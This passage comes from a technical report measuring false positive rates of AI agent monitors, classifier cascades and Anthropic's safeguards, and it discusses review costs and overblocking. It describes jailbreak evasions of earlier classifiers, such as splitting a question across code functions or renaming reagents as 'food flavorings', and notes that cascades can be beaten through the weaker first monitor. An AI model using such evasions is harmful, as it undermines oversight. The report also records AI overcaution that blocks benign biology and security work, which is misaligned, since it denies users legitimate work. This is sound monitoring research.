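4. A language model reads each unit and writes a rule for when it occurs, such as "knee pain leads to orthopedics". It then merges the rules for units with the same tools, so that knee pain and arm pain both lead to orthopedics.

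TraceAegis first checks whether each unit in a new trace has occurred before. If they all have, a language model checks whether the conditions fit the rules. For example, a trace that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the structural check but should fail the language model's check on meaning.

The other agent handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. For each agent, the researchers collected 1,300 benign traces and 300 abnormal ones. The table below shows the FPRs implied by their reported precision and recall, which also imply that each test used about 300 benign traces. The last two columns show the results when the same language model judged traces without the profile.

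| Model and agent | TraceAegis FPR | TraceAegis TPR | Model alone FPR | Model alone TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 3.3% | 96.3% | 5.0% | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 7.0% | 93.3% | 4.0% | 75.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, clinic | 7.7% | 97.0% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, purchasing | 6.0% | 93.3% | 2.3% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, clinic | 36% | 93.3% | 52% | 76.0% |

With the two stronger models, the profile greatly improved detection, but it raised the false positive rate in three of the four cases. If 1% of traces were abnormal, precision with these two models would be between 11% and 23%.

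TraceAegis depends on splitting traces into units. Without this step, it would have flagged about 74% of the benign clinic traces instead of 7.7% with GPT-OSS, and about 49% instead of 3.3% with DeepSeek. A profile made of whole traces evidently cannot cover the range of routes that even this simple agent takes.

The benign traces are much tidier than traces of real work. The researchers wrote symptom descriptions and purchase requests, gave them to agents with fixed workflows, and recorded the calls. They define a benign trace as one with a valid request and tools that respond as expected, which excludes traces in which a tool fails and the agent recovers.

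The method would probably handle such traces badly. In the calendar example, the direct route puts checking free times one level above moving the meeting. In the route with errors, the agent tries to move the meeting first, so a profile built from direct routes alone would reject it. If the operator added that trace to the benign data, the algorithm would put both tools on the same level, and the profile would lose their usual order.

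The profile may also exclude rare but legitimate cases, because the prompt for merging rules has the language model keep conditions that appear in most instances and remove outliers. A rare symptom that correctly leads to orthopedics could therefore disappear from the rule, and the profile would permit only what is typical.

The researchers also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 traces that the company's testers had deliberately disrupted. The researchers don't report an FPR for the company's ordinary traces, which would have been the best evidence of how TraceAegis performs on real work.

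Anthropic defines much of normal behavior with written rules. Claude Code's monitor never receives file reads or edits inside the user's project, because the company allows them in advance. The monitor's instructions also list exceptions for benign actions that match a blocking rule, such as installing software packages that the project already declares. Rules like these can permit an action that has never occurred before, but only if someone anticipates it.

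### What tool-call metadata leaves out

The deviation in the calendar task differs from the direct route only in the content of one call. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much worse a detector performs without content. One version read metadata: the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of its arguments (a number that is the same whenever the arguments are identical). Another read embeddings of the arguments and responses.

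On tasks that were not in the training data, the AUROC was 0.64 with metadata and 0.89 with content. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, did better with content than the neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.975. It caught 92.7% of attacked sessions at a false positive rate of 7.1%.

A detector that reads content can still miss a small change. In one run, a neural network that read content caught 87% of attacks that altered both a tool's arguments and its response, but only 37% of the 57 attacks that altered the arguments alone. Copying a stranger into an email would alter only the arguments.

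### Leakage between tasks

When Zavrak split the sessions at random, so that training and test data shared tasks, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.90 with metadata and from 0.89 to 0.99 with content.

A detector can learn to recognize a task instead of an attack when some tasks have more attacked sessions than others. Suppose the data contain 40 attacked sessions and one benign session for a task that sets an alarm. A detector can learn that using the alarm tool means an attack. It will then do well on other sessions from the same task but flag ordinary users who set alarms. The hash of the arguments makes this worse because the detector can use it to recognize an exact call from training. To prevent this leakage, Zavrak put all sessions from a task in the same part of the data.

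Separating training and test tasks may not be enough. When Abbasi and colleagues held out whole tasks in *AgentDrift*, AUROC did not detectably change, because all tasks in a domain use the same set of tools. When they hid every tool name at test time, as if the tools were new, the FPR of a neural network that reads call sequences rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, and that of a logistic regression from 19.2% to 65.7%.

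The neural network's training data contained no unknown tools, so its response to one was largely arbitrary. Abbasi and colleagues trained another version with a random fifth of the tool names hidden, and its false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many names they hid in the test. An evaluation should therefore hold out tools as well as tasks, especially if users can connect their own tools.

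### More attacks than benign sessions

Zavrak's main dataset, RAS-Eval, contains 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Attacks make up 86% of the sessions, whereas in deployment nearly all sessions would be benign. If only 1% of sessions were attacked, XGBoost's precision would be about 12%. Its 7.1% false positive rate is also uncertain, because a fifth of the tasks contains only about 120 benign sessions, so that rate amounts to eight or nine false alarms.

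Eight models produced the benign sessions, but all of the attacks target a single model, GLM-4-Flash. A detector could therefore score well by treating GLM-4-Flash's style as a sign of attack.

Zavrak controls for this only in part. A classifier trained on the metadata of benign sessions could not tell which ones came from GLM-4-Flash (AUROC 0.41, below chance), so the model's identity is unlikely to explain the metadata results. But the study has no such check for content, where a model's style is most likely to show, and Zavrak acknowledges that the embeddings could reveal the model. The gap between 0.64 and 0.89 may therefore partly reflect how one model writes. Comparing benign and attacked sessions from GLM-4-Flash alone would settle the question, but the dataset has too few benign sessions from that model.

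A second dataset, ATBench, has 502 benign sessions and 497 attacked ones. The classifiers that read content had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.78 there, with FPRs of 21% to 31%, so 0.89 is not a general figure for such detectors. The lower scores don't prove that style helped on RAS-Eval, because ATBench has shorter sessions and subtler attacks.

### Where the 66.7% false positive rate comes from

Zavrak also mentions an earlier detector that flagged 66.7% of benign traces. That figure, from Del Rosario's *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026), represents 10 of only 15 benign traces. With so few traces, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 88%.

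Del Rosario fine-tuned a security-focused language model with 8 billion parameters and asked it to label 30 traces as benign, suspicious or malicious.

| | Labeled benign | Labeled suspicious | Labeled malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 benign traces | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 malicious traces | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The 66.7% figure makes the model look better than it was. The model labeled no trace benign, and it labeled benign traces malicious slightly more often than it did malicious ones. If "suspicious" counts as a flag, the false positive rate and the true positive rate were both 100%.

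The model made these mistakes on ordinary work. It described querying a database, generating a PDF and emailing the report as data exfiltration. It described checking disk usage and logging the result as an attempt to exhaust resources. It described a routine software pipeline, which ran tests and deployed the code to a staging server, as privilege escalation.

Del Rosario blames the training data and estimates that about 90% of it focused on attacks. That estimate looks too high, since the paper lists about 19,000 examples about helpfulness and factual accuracy, nearly a quarter of the 80,851 examples. But those 19,000 are not agent traces. The training data also included 35,026 synthetic traces, and every kind the paper describes involves an attack or a violation. If the model saw few benign traces, it could easily have learned to treat any series of tool calls as an attack.

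Del Rosario expanded the instructions with a statement that most business workflows are benign, lists of warning signs and harmless signs, and two worked examples. The results were identical, even though one example was a benign trace that queried a database, generated a PDF and emailed the report, just as one of the test traces did.

Del Rosario concludes that the data caused the failure and that prompting cannot fix it. That is plausible, but the study tested only one improved prompt and did not include a version trained on balanced data. The model had scored 74% on a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, but that knowledge did not help it recognize ordinary work.

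### Normal runs with errors inserted

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses far more normal data, starting from 37,625 expert demonstrations in which agents solve math problems, write code, browse the web and carry out other tasks. A language model checked the reasoning in each run and rejected 8.4% of the runs. The researchers then inserted an error at a chosen step and had a language model write the rest of the run as if the error had happened. Pairing each altered run with its original gave 63,484 runs, half of them normal.

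In the inserted errors, the agent fails the task, takes unnecessary steps, or continues when the task is impossible or already finished. Few of these are security problems. The paper defines a run as anomalous if a shorter one would have achieved the same result, so the benign calendar trace with errors would count as an anomaly. That definition suits an operator who wants to save computation, but in a safety monitor it would produce false positives.

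| Detector | Precision | Recall | Error correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 79.1% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 76.2% | 69.6% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD (Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned) | 82.9% | 82.5% | 53.8% |

Training helped a lot, particularly in finding the step where a run went wrong. The paper gives no FPR, but with equal numbers of normal and anomalous runs, these figures imply that TrajAD's miss rate and FPR total about 35%. That is far too many errors for a monitor that interrupts agents, even if most are misses.

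TrajAD also did well on a kind of task left out of training, in which agents act in a simulated physical environment. Its F1 on these tasks was 83.1%, nearly the same as the 83.8% with them included in training. However, the same procedure produced the anomalies in these tasks and in the training data. A language model wrote the end of every anomalous run, whereas the normal runs were untouched demonstrations, so the detector may have learned to recognize the rewriting. The researchers could test this by having the same model rewrite the ends of normal runs without adding an error.

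### Trading missed misbehavior for false alarms

*AutoMonitor-Bench* pairs a benign response with a misbehaving one for each of 1,505 requests. This prevents the leakage that Zavrak found, because a monitor cannot work out the label from the task. Most of the benchmark consists of answers, code and written reasoning, so it is better evidence about how models judge misbehavior than about tool use.

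The researchers tested 22 language models as monitors. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). But some models were worse than others on both measures, so an operator can sometimes reduce both kinds of error by changing models.

When the researchers asked the monitor to quote evidence of misbehavior, it missed fewer safety and permission violations but raised many more false alarms. They suggest that the request encourages a monitor to read too much into text that is easy to quote.

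Fine-tuning improved detection of the misbehavior used in training but led to many errors elsewhere. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on that category fell from 59% to zero, with an FPR of only 3%. But it missed 86% of the cases in which code exploited a loophole in the task. Training on sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken view, reduced misses in almost every category but raised the FPR to between 64% and 93%. A monitor can therefore appear to generalize to new misbehavior when it is just flagging most behavior, including benign behavior.

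### How well benchmark runs represent real work

| Source | Benign data | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Ruan and colleagues | 1,300 traces for each of two agents | Written requests and fixed workflows |
| Zavrak, main dataset | 605 sessions | Eight models on 80 benchmark tasks |
| *AgentDrift* | 4,000 runs and 1,500 hard negatives | Generated by a language model |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | About 31,700 runs | Expert demonstrations, filtered for quality |
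| Del Rosario | 15 traces | Labeled by hand |
| Anthropic | 10,000 tool calls | Employees' use of Claude Code |

Benchmark runs are good enough to rule out a bad monitor. A monitor that flags an emailed report as data theft will be useless in an office, and 15 traces were enough to discover that. Benchmark runs may also reasonably stand in for real traffic from an agent with a fixed workflow, such as the clinic assistant, which has few legitimate ways to do its job. They are a poor substitute for traffic from a general coding agent, whose users constantly bring new tools, broken software and vague requests, because a low FPR on tidy runs reveals little about how a monitor will handle those.

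A low FPR can also come from the way a benchmark was made. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in *AgentDrift*, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999. The word "2026" appeared in 74% of benign training runs but 5% of attacked ones, one of many differences between the templates that produced them. On recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, the same classifier had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. None of the detectors the team trained on *AgentDrift* did better on those runs.

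Anthropic's 10,000 tool calls are the closest to real work, but they come from one product and the employees of one AI company. In describing the test, Anthropic doesn't mention anyone checking that all of the calls were benign, so some of the roughly 40 blocks may have been correct. Before making the monitor the default for most users in 2026, Anthropic also analyzed production sessions and ran a study with 1,053 paid testers. It reports that the monitor did at least as well as human approval on every measure, though that is a modest standard because users approve 93% of the requests they see.

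None of these studies ran the same monitor on both benchmark runs and real benign work, so they don't show how much a benchmark understates the FPR. Anthropic's results suggest that the difference between synthetic and real cases could be large for harmful actions. Its monitor missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of real overeager actions, although these are also different kinds of behavior.

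Real traces are harder to label because a mistake may become visible only after the session. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows. Nothing seemed wrong until the user ran it and complained. An operator that collects benign traces should therefore keep each one with the original request, any failed calls and, where its privacy rules allow, the user's later reactions.

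## Handling flags and counting what false positives cost

An operator can respond to a flag in roughly five ways. A false positive matters little if the operator only runs a second automated check, but a great deal if it closes the user's account.

| Response to a flag | Cost of a false flag to the user | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Second automated check | Usually nothing, sometimes a short delay | Computation |
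| Answer from a weaker model | A worse answer | Complaints and some lost use |
| Block | No answer, or an unfinished task | Support requests and lost use |
| Human review | Privacy | Several minutes of paid work |
| Closed account | All use of the service, including harmless use | An appeal or a lost customer |

The same response to a flag can disrupt work more in one product than in another. When a safeguard intervenes on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a weaker Claude Opus model normally takes over. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives benchmark results with the safeguards switched on. Opus finished the affected tasks in most of the tests, but in OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, they scored zero.

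Users can also lose trust in the operator. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models were at first invisible to users. The company apologized, made them visible and warned of more false positives while it refined its classifiers. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that by November some users were accusing Claude of sabotaging their machine learning research. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic does not degrade such answers when the model is in use, though it had limited some AI research skills in training. These cases may therefore have involved no flags. But users who know that a company once intervened invisibly have some reason to suspect it is doing so again when the model makes an ordinary mistake.

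### How a cascade saves computation

A second automated check is the cheapest response, and a cascade is built around it.

1. A cheap monitor scores every item.
2. If the score is below an escalation threshold, the item passes and nothing else checks it.
3. If the score is above the threshold, a more accurate and costly monitor examines the item.
4. The operator blocks or allows the item according to the second monitor's score, or a combination of both scores.

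Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the average cost per item as

cost = c₁ + f × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two monitors and f is the share of items that the first one escalates. They calculate f from harmless items alone, because harmful ones are too rare to affect the bill. The cascade is cheaper than running the second monitor on everything as long as c₁ is less than (1 − f) × c₂.

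In Anthropic's first cascade, the first monitor cost about a third as much per item as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second monitor costs 1 unit per item, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per item, and the first monitor accounts for 77% of that. Escalating less traffic could therefore save at most the remaining 23%, so Anthropic needed a cheaper first monitor to save much more.

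An activation probe adds almost no compute. If it escalates 5.5% of traffic, average compute falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier figure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) reports the same saving for its final system.

### How Anthropic's cascade decides

The previous-generation safeguard used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers got around the prompt classifier by scattering a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and having the model reassemble it. They got around the answer classifier by having the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings".

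Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. Attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 before. The rate halved, though 2 is a small number to base a rate on. The new classifier also cost 50% more to run, so the team turned to cascades.

In the final version, the probe reads the internal states of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. Two features of the probe's training reduce false positives. First, the researchers average its score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word does not get an exchange flagged. In deployment, a running average replaces this window. Second, the training penalty depends mostly on the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. A high score on a harmless exchange is therefore penalized heavily, which is appropriate because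 a single flag in deployment cuts off the rest of the answer.

When the probe's score crosses the escalation threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier),

where each z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Suppose the threshold for refusal is zero. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25 and the exchange passes. If the classifier gives only −2, the final score is 0.2 and the user gets a refusal, even though the more expensive monitor judged the exchange harmless.

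The combination works because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and together they missed fewer attacks than either did alone. In that experiment, the researchers chose the weights that did best on the test set, so the measured gain is probably a little too high.

### Why the two false positive rates do not multiply

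Suppose the first monitor flags 5.5% of benign items, and the second, run alone, would flag 0.1%. It is tempting to multiply these rates and expect the cascade to flag 0.0055%. That is correct only if the two monitors make mistakes independently. The general formula for a cascade in which both monitors must flag an item is

joint FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂|₁,

where FPR₂|₁ is the second monitor's false positive rate on the benign items that the first has already flagged. These are the hard cases. The toxicologist's question about lethal doses worries both monitors for the same reason. If the first monitor flags every benign item that the second would flag, the joint rate is 0.1%, which is 18 times the product.

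Even a weak correlation matters. If r is the correlation between the two monitors' flags on benign items, and p₁ and p₂ are their separate false positive rates, then

joint FPR = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With a correlation of r = 0.05, the joint rate is about 0.042%, more than seven times the product of the two rates. The highest possible r for these rates is only 0.13, so a correlation that sounds negligible can be a large fraction of the maximum.

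Judging by Anthropic's figures, the flags from the two monitors in its first cascade seem to overlap a lot. The first monitor escalated about a tenth of traffic, and the second alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat. If their flags were independent, the cascade should have refused about a tenth as much traffic as a single classifier calibrated to the same 0.1% rate. The cascade refused 0.036% of production traffic, and the single classifier refused 0.038%. This is only a rough check, because the two systems used different classifiers and some of the refusals may have been correct.

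Combining two monitors can help when their errors overlap only partly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its second monitor alone. They think this is because the first monitor removed many items that the second would have flagged wrongly and few that it would have flagged correctly.

### What the first monitor loses for good

The same structure limits detection. If the first monitor escalates 95% of harmful items and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. Even a perfect second monitor could not raise that above 95%, because the other 5% of harmful items never reach it.

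This means attackers only have to fool the weaker monitor. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a cascade's good results on a fixed test set may not hold up against people who look for such gaps, and their own test included no such people. For its first cascade, Anthropic set the escalation threshold so that the first monitor flagged the vast majority of its recorded attacks. Expert attackers still found universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden questions in an area, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The paper does not give the stage at which those attacks got through.

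Operators can measure how often the first monitor drops harmful exchanges by staging attacks, provided that the attackers know about the monitor and try to get past it. This is much more practical than sending a random sample of the dropped exchanges to the second monitor, because so few of them are harmful. On the hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, a first monitor that escalates 5.5% of traffic, including 95 of the harmful exchanges, drops about 9.45 million exchanges a day, 5 of them harmful. A 1% sample would contain 94,500 exchanges a day and, on average, one harmful exchange every 20 days.

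### How many people it takes to read the flags

Reviewers' time limits how many flags people can check. If the hypothetical service's monitor has an FPR of 0.05%, it produces about 5,000 false flags a day. At five minutes each, reading them takes about 417 hours, which is a day's work for 52 reviewers reading for eight hours without a break. Because traffic also arrives at weekends, the operator needs 73 reviewers working 40-hour weeks, plus more to allow for holidays, training and second opinions on difficult cases.

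The 90 correct flags a day are mixed in with these, and finding each one takes about 4.7 hours of reading. A reviewer who gets through 96 flags a day will see fewer than two harmful ones on average, and will see none on almost one day in five. A reviewer who dismissed everything unread would be right 98% of the time, so the operator cannot judge reviewers by their accuracy. The operator could instead add known harmful examples to the queue and count how many the reviewers miss.

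People who deal with mostly false alarms tend to stop paying attention to them, a problem called alert fatigue. The industrial studies that Axelsson cited suggested that most plant operators would lose trust in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false, and here 98% are. Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, which may be a more recent sign of alert fatigue, but many of those requests deserve approval, so the rate doesn't show how often users approve without reading. How quickly trained reviewers tire of misuse flags is an open question, and a monitor's operator should measure this before relying on them.

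Anthropic plans to move some of this work to its customers. Under its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, businesses keep their data on cloud infrastructure they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. This improves privacy, as Anthropic says, but it also means that the customer pays for reviewing false flags and that the reviewer may be a colleague of the person who wrote the prompt.

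### Grouping flags by account

An operator can reduce review time by opening one case for each flagged account instead of one for each flag. The time saved depends on how the errors are distributed across accounts. In the earlier example with 50,000 users, random errors produce about 5,000 false flags on 4,760 accounts. Even if each account takes only five minutes, reviewers need 397 hours instead of 417. If the same flags fall on 500 users in a sensitive field, and each case takes 15 minutes because the reviewer reads ten flags together, they need 125 hours.

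Grouping also helps detect misuse that single items don't reveal. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that someone can split a large project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks, and that genuine researchers and would-be weapon makers can ask many of the same questions.

Ten flags on one account can look like ten pieces of evidence when they are one mistake repeated ten times. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic removes users who consistently try to jailbreak its models. A chemist who rewords a refused question five times could look like one of them. A serious attacker, meanwhile, can spread the work over many accounts. Operations that copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers often use thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic.

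Acting against an account can also be justified when each request looks like ordinary science. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Work that could support weapons development may still be legitimate, and wrongly blocking a researcher would harm them far more than refusing one question.

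### Who received the false flags in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Anthropic told TIME that it wanted to target only the most pernicious misuse, but even a narrow target can produce false positives. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* is an Anthropic help page about filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It warns developers that git commit hashes (the strings of characters that identify versions of code), other encoded data and long, complicated instructions can trigger the filters because they resemble attempts to disguise a request. The filters can therefore flag requests from programmers whose work has nothing to do with weapons.

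Complaints grew after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, summarizing coverage by The Register, attributes a surge in reported false positives to an updated classifier for the company's acceptable use policy. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, posted on a developer forum, a user called pell described asking how one would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The chat paused, and a notice said that the filters "occasionally pause normal, safe chats" and offered an older model.

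Other companies' support staff had to deal with the errors too. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported the refusals as a bug. Cursor's support staff replied that the errors came from Anthropic and were affecting many users with legitimate code, and that the user could switch to another model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

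These reports establish that the errors happened, but they cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many requests went through without trouble.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a stricter policy. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic also set a wide "safety margin" in cybersecurity, so the classifiers block even requests that are probably benign. Security researchers noticed at once. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that the model rejected anything tangentially related to security, even reading a blog post. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that Fable 5 had routed his routine incident response and forensic work to Opus 4.8.

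Much of this would count as benign under the policy Anthropic later published for Fable 5, which divides security work into four categories. The classifiers should block plainly offensive work, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals do every day, such as penetration testing. They should allow much of the low-risk category, though the company admits to blocking a large fraction of it. The benign category includes debugging, secure coding, log analysis and incident response, and any block there is a false positive. Lee's complaint is therefore at least partly about the classifier, whereas a penetration tester's would be about the policy.

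Anthropic gave only one overall rate, that a weaker model took over in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct blocks, as The Hacker News (2026) noted, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief mistook it for a false positive rate of roughly 5%. It is also an average over all users, so a biologist can learn very little from it about their own sessions.

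*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test that produced false-positive rates by subject, sent 120 MMLU exam questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them (36%), while the older Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
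| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how electrons release energy in cells. This is strong evidence of overblocking in biology, but the 36% figure does not estimate how often real traffic would be blocked. The test used the first 15 questions from each of eight hand-picked subjects, four of them in or near the life sciences. If those four subjects made up 2% of a service's traffic and nothing else triggered the safeguards, the same results would imply an overall block rate of about 1.4%.

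The zero for computer security also doesn't contradict what the security researchers reported, because the exam questions test concepts and the researchers were asking the model to do work.

Anthropic then narrowed some of its safeguards. In August, it rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, spelled out more benign uses, and retrained it. Biology-related handovers to the weaker model fell by about 85%. With Fable 5.1, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also describes this as a 60% cut in false positives, but part of the drop came from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 could not do freely, so some of the blocks that disappeared were correct under the old policy. Since Anthropic did not publish the starting rates, outsiders cannot calculate how many false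 positives remain.

### Appeals, exemptions and vetted access

The simplest remedies leave the work to the user. Anthropic's help page for Sonnet 4.5 suggests rewording the request, removing encoded text, automatically sending the request to an older model, or contacting support. Switching models works immediately. Contacting support may help later users, but a response rarely comes in time for the person whose task has stopped, and people with a quick alternative may not bother to complain.

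Exemptions address false positives that repeatedly affect the same professionals. Anthropic exempts some users from certain classifiers after manually checking their organization's legitimacy, policy compliance and information security. It also runs verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Approved users can get Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards for their field. OpenAI has similar programs, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

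Vetted access favors established institutions. OpenAI's life science program accepts only select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and Anthropic initially released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations. An independent security researcher or a biology student in Nairobi could have a legitimate question and no way to qualify. Vetting is also slow. Anthropic blocked biology on Fable 5 in June. In August, it had just enrolled the first participants in its life sciences program and was still limiting other biology and chemistry researchers to Opus models.

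Vetting also leaves security risks. It establishes who a user is but not what they will ask later, and a stolen account with looser safeguards is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a way to avoid some of this risk, in which users receive a specific product of the model's work, such as a patch for a vulnerability, but cannot direct the model. This suits a company that wants its code fixed, but it would not help a researcher who needs to explore a problem.

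### How many false positives a severe risk can justify

The argument for a wide margin is strongest when a single missed item could be catastrophic. If each false block costs a user $10 in lost time, the hypothetical service's 5,000 false blocks a day cost about $18 million a year. A monitor that guards against an attack that would do $100 billion of damage would offset that cost by lowering the yearly probability of the attack by about 1 in 5,500. That change is too small to measure, but it is not absurd to hope that a good safeguard against biological weapons would achieve it.

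The same monitor is harder to justify for fraud or other common misuse. It produces about 55 false blocks for every correct one, so each correct block has to prevent more than about $550 of damage to outweigh the false ones.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives another reason for the margin. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier, so if the classifier's boundary lies well inside benign territory, what they unlock is probably harmless. Anthropic also argues that the realistic alternative in biology was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months, which would have helped nobody. Some of the people affected agreed. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* quotes Matt Suiche, a security researcher who had complained that even "write secure code" set off the safeguards, as preferring a launch with safeguards that catch too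 many people at first and are loosened later.

One argument against tolerating false positives is that blocked users can turn to other models. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026), a test of how models respond to biological requests, notes that some models refuse benign science while others freely provide high-risk information. A blocked vaccine researcher can go to one of the permissive models, and so can an attacker. If an attacker could get the same help elsewhere nine times out of ten, the monitor would prevent only a tenth of the damage it appears to prevent, while its false positives would block just as much legitimate work. In security, false positives also hinder defensive work, because an analyst who can't get help with an intrusion takes longer to remove the intruder.

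In June, Anthropic accepted more false positives on Fable 5 to block a single technique. Researchers at Amazon had used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. The US government then restricted the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but, it acknowledges, flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. The extra flags seem to outweigh the harm prevented, but without the classifier the suspension might have lasted longer, which would have disrupted legitimate users much more.

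The tradeoff in blocking broadly also changes with time. A broad block for the first few weeks after a launch gives the operator time to learn what its users ask and to retrain the classifier. If the block lasts much longer, the researchers it affects will have either moved their work to another model or gone without one.

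## Keeping a monitor valid as legitimate use changes

An operator sets a threshold and measures an FPR for the traffic, policy and model it has at the time. Four kinds of change can make the threshold and the measured FPR out of date.

| Change | Example | Score of a given item | Correct label of a given item |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mix of users or products | Coding agents grow from 5% to 30% of traffic | Same | Same |
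| New kinds of input | Users start pasting in whole code repositories | Same, but past data contain no such items | Same |
| Changed policy | The operator starts to allow searches for software vulnerabilities | Same | Different |
| New underlying model | A probe now reads the internal states of a different model | Different | Same |

Each change requires a different repair: reweighting the strata when the mix of traffic changes, collecting new data when a new kind of input appears, relabeling the data when the policy changes, and rescoring the old items when the model changes.

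### How fast use has changed

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, accounted for over half of usage by late 2025, about a year after the first widely adopted one came out. Asia's share of usage grew from 13% to 31% over the study period. Programming contributed most to the growth in prompt length, and its prompts averaged more than 20,000 tokens. A sample of benign traffic collected in early 2024 would have missed much of this change.

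These are shares of tokens, whereas an FPR is usually a share of requests. If a coding prompt has 20,000 tokens and a chat prompt has 500, coding can make up 30% of the tokens but only about 1% of the requests. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users. The figures also stop in late 2025, before Anthropic made its automatic monitor the default for most Claude Code users.

### When agents become a larger share of traffic

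Suppose a monitor has an FPR of 1% on coding agents and 0.05% on everything else. If agents make up 5% of benign traffic, the overall FPR is

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.05% ≈ 0.10%.

If they grow to 30%, it becomes

0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 0.05% ≈ 0.34%.

On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, false flags rise from about 9,750 to 33,500 a day, although the monitor treats each item as before. Agents' share of the false flags rises from about half to 90%.

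The overall rate can also rise even when the FPR on agents falls. If the team halves the FPR on agents to 0.5% during the same period, the overall rate still nearly doubles, to 0.19%. Keeping the overall rate at 0.10% would require an FPR of about 0.2% on agents.

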